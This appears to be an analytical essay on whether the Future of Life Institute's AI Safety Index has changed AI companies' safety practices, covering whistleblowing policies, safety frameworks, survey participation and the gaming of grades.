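| xAI | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | No public policy |
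| xAI | Bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Final framework is public, but weaker than the draft in places |
| Z.ai | Publish the framework it promised in Seoul | No framework |
| DeepSeek | Develop and publish a framework | No framework |
| All | Publish a first plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | No explicit strategy, even at the top three companies |

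Publishing a whistleblowing policy is among the easiest safety measures, but only one of the four companies followed even part of the institute's advice.

### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI may have gained points in the Index for a whistleblowing policy it had already published when the first edition came out in December 2024. The institute's press release by Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, says that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind after that edition partly by "publicly posting a whistleblower policy". But the copy of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) on the company's website has the version number "v.10.2024". According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published it after a public row over non-disclosure agreements that seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. The first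 Index had one indicator on whistleblowing and the Summer 2025 edition had three, so the same policy may have earned more points in the later edition.

Anthropic's case is stronger, because it acted after the institute's advice. The order of events was:

- **July 2025:** The institute advised Anthropic to publish its full policy. In the same month, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories.
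- **September 2025:** Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers. The governor signed it late that month.
- **November 2025:** The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded Anthropic's survey answer that it planned to share more of its policy soon.
- **December 2025:** Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

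The Index may have helped, since the Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies with private whistleblowing policies why they keep them private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). But AIWI was asking for the same thing and had helped the institute assess whistleblowing policies, so the two sources of pressure weren't fully separate. The EU code of practice also lists publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record*, 2025). Neither AIWI nor Transformer mentions the Index in its account of Anthropic's decision.

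AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says Anthropic was the first AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That claim seems a little generous given SB 53 and the EU code, though neither forced Anthropic to publish when it did.

Companies also watch each other. OpenAI later revised its whistleblower policy, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that this followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other companies. Pressure can also backfire, however. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

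### Safety frameworks

All six companies in the first Index promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, seven months before they received a grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by then. Meta and xAI followed in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) praised both for it.

Companies often publish frameworks without a grade from the institute, and some don't publish one even after several Fs. Seven of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored in December 2025 have never appeared in the Index: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Four companies in the Index still have no framework. This comparison of graded and ungraded companies is rough because the institute chooses companies for their capable models, and three of the four without a framework are Chinese and face different rules.

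The institute itself links the latest round of frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. Although the fines under SB 53 are small for these companies, a legal duty is harder for them to ignore than a bad grade.

### Answering the survey

Companies' participation in the institute's survey is the clearest sign that they care about the Index, because they have no other reason to take part.

| Edition | Questions | Companies that answered | Share of all graded companies | Share of the six companies in every edition |
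|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 85 | xAI, Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Winter 2025 | 34 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 35 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 5 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

The Summer 2025 row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

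The timing is consistent with companies competing for rank. OpenAI declined to take part in the first edition and finished behind Google DeepMind. It answered the next survey and moved ahead, and the institute put Google DeepMind's fall in the headline of its press release. Google DeepMind answered the following survey. Meta did not answer the Winter 2025 survey and slipped to sixth, then took part in the next edition. But the survey had also become much shorter, so answering it took less work.

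Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and said of the participation by more than half the companies, "It shows that they care." But the share taking part had fallen from 63% to 56% since the previous edition, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which joined the Index later, have never answered it. xAI stopped after answering three times, though its answers had probably helped its grades. If companies cared strongly about their rank, xAI would have had good reason to continue.

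Outsiders learn more about a company from a completed survey, but the survey doesn't make a model safer unless its questions lead someone inside the company to change something. Tegmark may know of such cases, but he gave Axios no example.

### What got worse

In July 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for not training on user data and for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants. The next month, Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations by default. By the Winter 2025 edition, its latest round of risk assessment lacked a human uplift trial.

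The grades barely reflected this. Anthropic's Current Harms grade fell from a B- to a C+, then returned to a B- in Summer 2026, although the company had not reversed the change. Its Risk Assessment grade rose from a C+ to a B in the edition that reported the missing trial. Other indicators affect both grades, so the letters don't show how much each change affected them. But if a company can drop a practice that earned it praise and get a better grade, the grade gives it little reason to keep the practice.

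Anthropic may have run its later uplift trials on Opus 4.6 in response to the criticism, but it didn't repeat them for Opus 4.7. All four companies that weakened their pledges to pause were in every edition of the Index, and two of them, Anthropic and Meta, received a better Safety Frameworks grade in Summer 2026 than in Winter 2025.

### Improvement on paper

A company can raise some grades by publishing more documents, using firmer wording or signing a commitment. In Summer 2026, reviewers gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". SaferAI's ratings are even easier to raise this way because they depend entirely on what a framework promises. G42's third place shows how much advice from someone who knows the criteria might help.

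Z.ai could raise its overall score from 0.88 to about 1.30, almost level with Meta's 1.32, by publishing two documents, without any change to its models. A framework that earned the same C- as Meta's, up from Z.ai's current D-, would add (1.7 − 0.7) / 6 = 0.17 points. A whistleblowing policy that earned a B on the two indicators for transparency and quality, where Z.ai now presumably gets nothing, would add 3.0 × 2 / 24 = 0.25 points if reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally.

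Those documents would have some value, since staff could use the whistleblowing policy and outsiders could criticise the framework. But a written policy is weak evidence of what happens to the people who rely on it. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and that 95% of documented cases of retaliation involved people who had reported internally. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaints. The institute had nevertheless told four other companies to match OpenAI's standard of transparency.

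AIWI wants companies to go further and publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. Those numbers would be harder to improve by rewriting a policy, though a company could still make them look better by discouraging reports or defining retaliation narrowly.

#### Which kind of harm is easier to improve on paper?

Companies can raise their grades more easily on catastrophic risk, where they write much of the evidence themselves, than on present harms, where much of it comes from outsiders. The grades of the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are consistent with this. The table shows their average grade points, calculated from the published letter grades.

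| Edition | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Summer 2025 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| Winter 2025 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Summer 2026 | 2.33 | 2.23 |

The companies' average grade for Safety Frameworks more than doubled, while their average for Current Harms ended close to where it began. Some of the rise is probably real, since the frameworks became more detailed and covered more risks. But the panel and the indicators also changed between editions, and SaferAI supplied the framework grades in Summer 2025, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better frameworks and how much from changes in grading.

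Existential Safety grades have been much harder to raise by publishing documents. Companies have released more research and more statements about extreme risks, but none has ever scored above a D+ in this category. Reviewers seem to want evidence that a plan would work, which companies can't easily provide by writing a longer document.

Companies can also game their grades on present harms. The benchmarks are public, so a company could train its model on similar questions and score better without making the model safer in ordinary conversations. It could also improve its grade by rewriting its privacy policy. But it can't change the record of how people have already used its model, as with Grok.

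### Evidence from other rated industries

Research on other industries suggests that ratings can change behaviour. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred companies whose environmental records a rating agency scored for socially responsible investors. Because the agency had expanded its coverage, they could compare newly rated companies with others over the same period. Companies with poor first ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

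Some of this should apply to AI companies, which also have cheap improvements available and face growing regulation. But the environmental study used companies' reported toxic emissions to measure results separately from the rating, and there is no similar measure of how likely an AI company is to cause a catastrophe. The Index also grades only nine companies, including nearly all the leading developers, so there are few comparable ungraded companies to compare them with.

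Rankings can distort behaviour, as they have at law schools. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder interviewed law school administrators and faculty about the *U.S. News* rankings. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some placed students with lower scores in part-time programs, which the rankings didn't count at the time, and some hired their own graduates temporarily to raise their employment rates.

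AI companies could game the Index in similar ways, such as by commissioning an outside test from a friendly evaluator. Law schools had a stronger reason to game their rankings, however, because applicants use them to choose a school. If few customers choose a chatbot by its developer's safety grade, companies have less reason either to game the Index or to improve.

### Legislators, investors and buyers

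The institute says that policymakers and practitioners rely on the Index, and asks regulators how to make it more useful to them. But neither its account of the Summer 2026 results nor Axios's coverage names a legislator, investor or buyer who acted on a grade. eWeek recommends that businesses use the Index to compare suppliers, but that doesn't show that any have. Some uses may be private, since a bank that drops a supplier rarely publishes its reasons.

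The documented influence is that of laws on grades, since the grading sheets now cite SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as reference points for reviewers. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute, but the project covers training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

When the Summer 2025 grades came out, the institute's Tegmark said that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that legally binding standards were the only solution. If he is right, embarrassing companies will achieve little, and the Index will do most of its good by persuading legislators to act.
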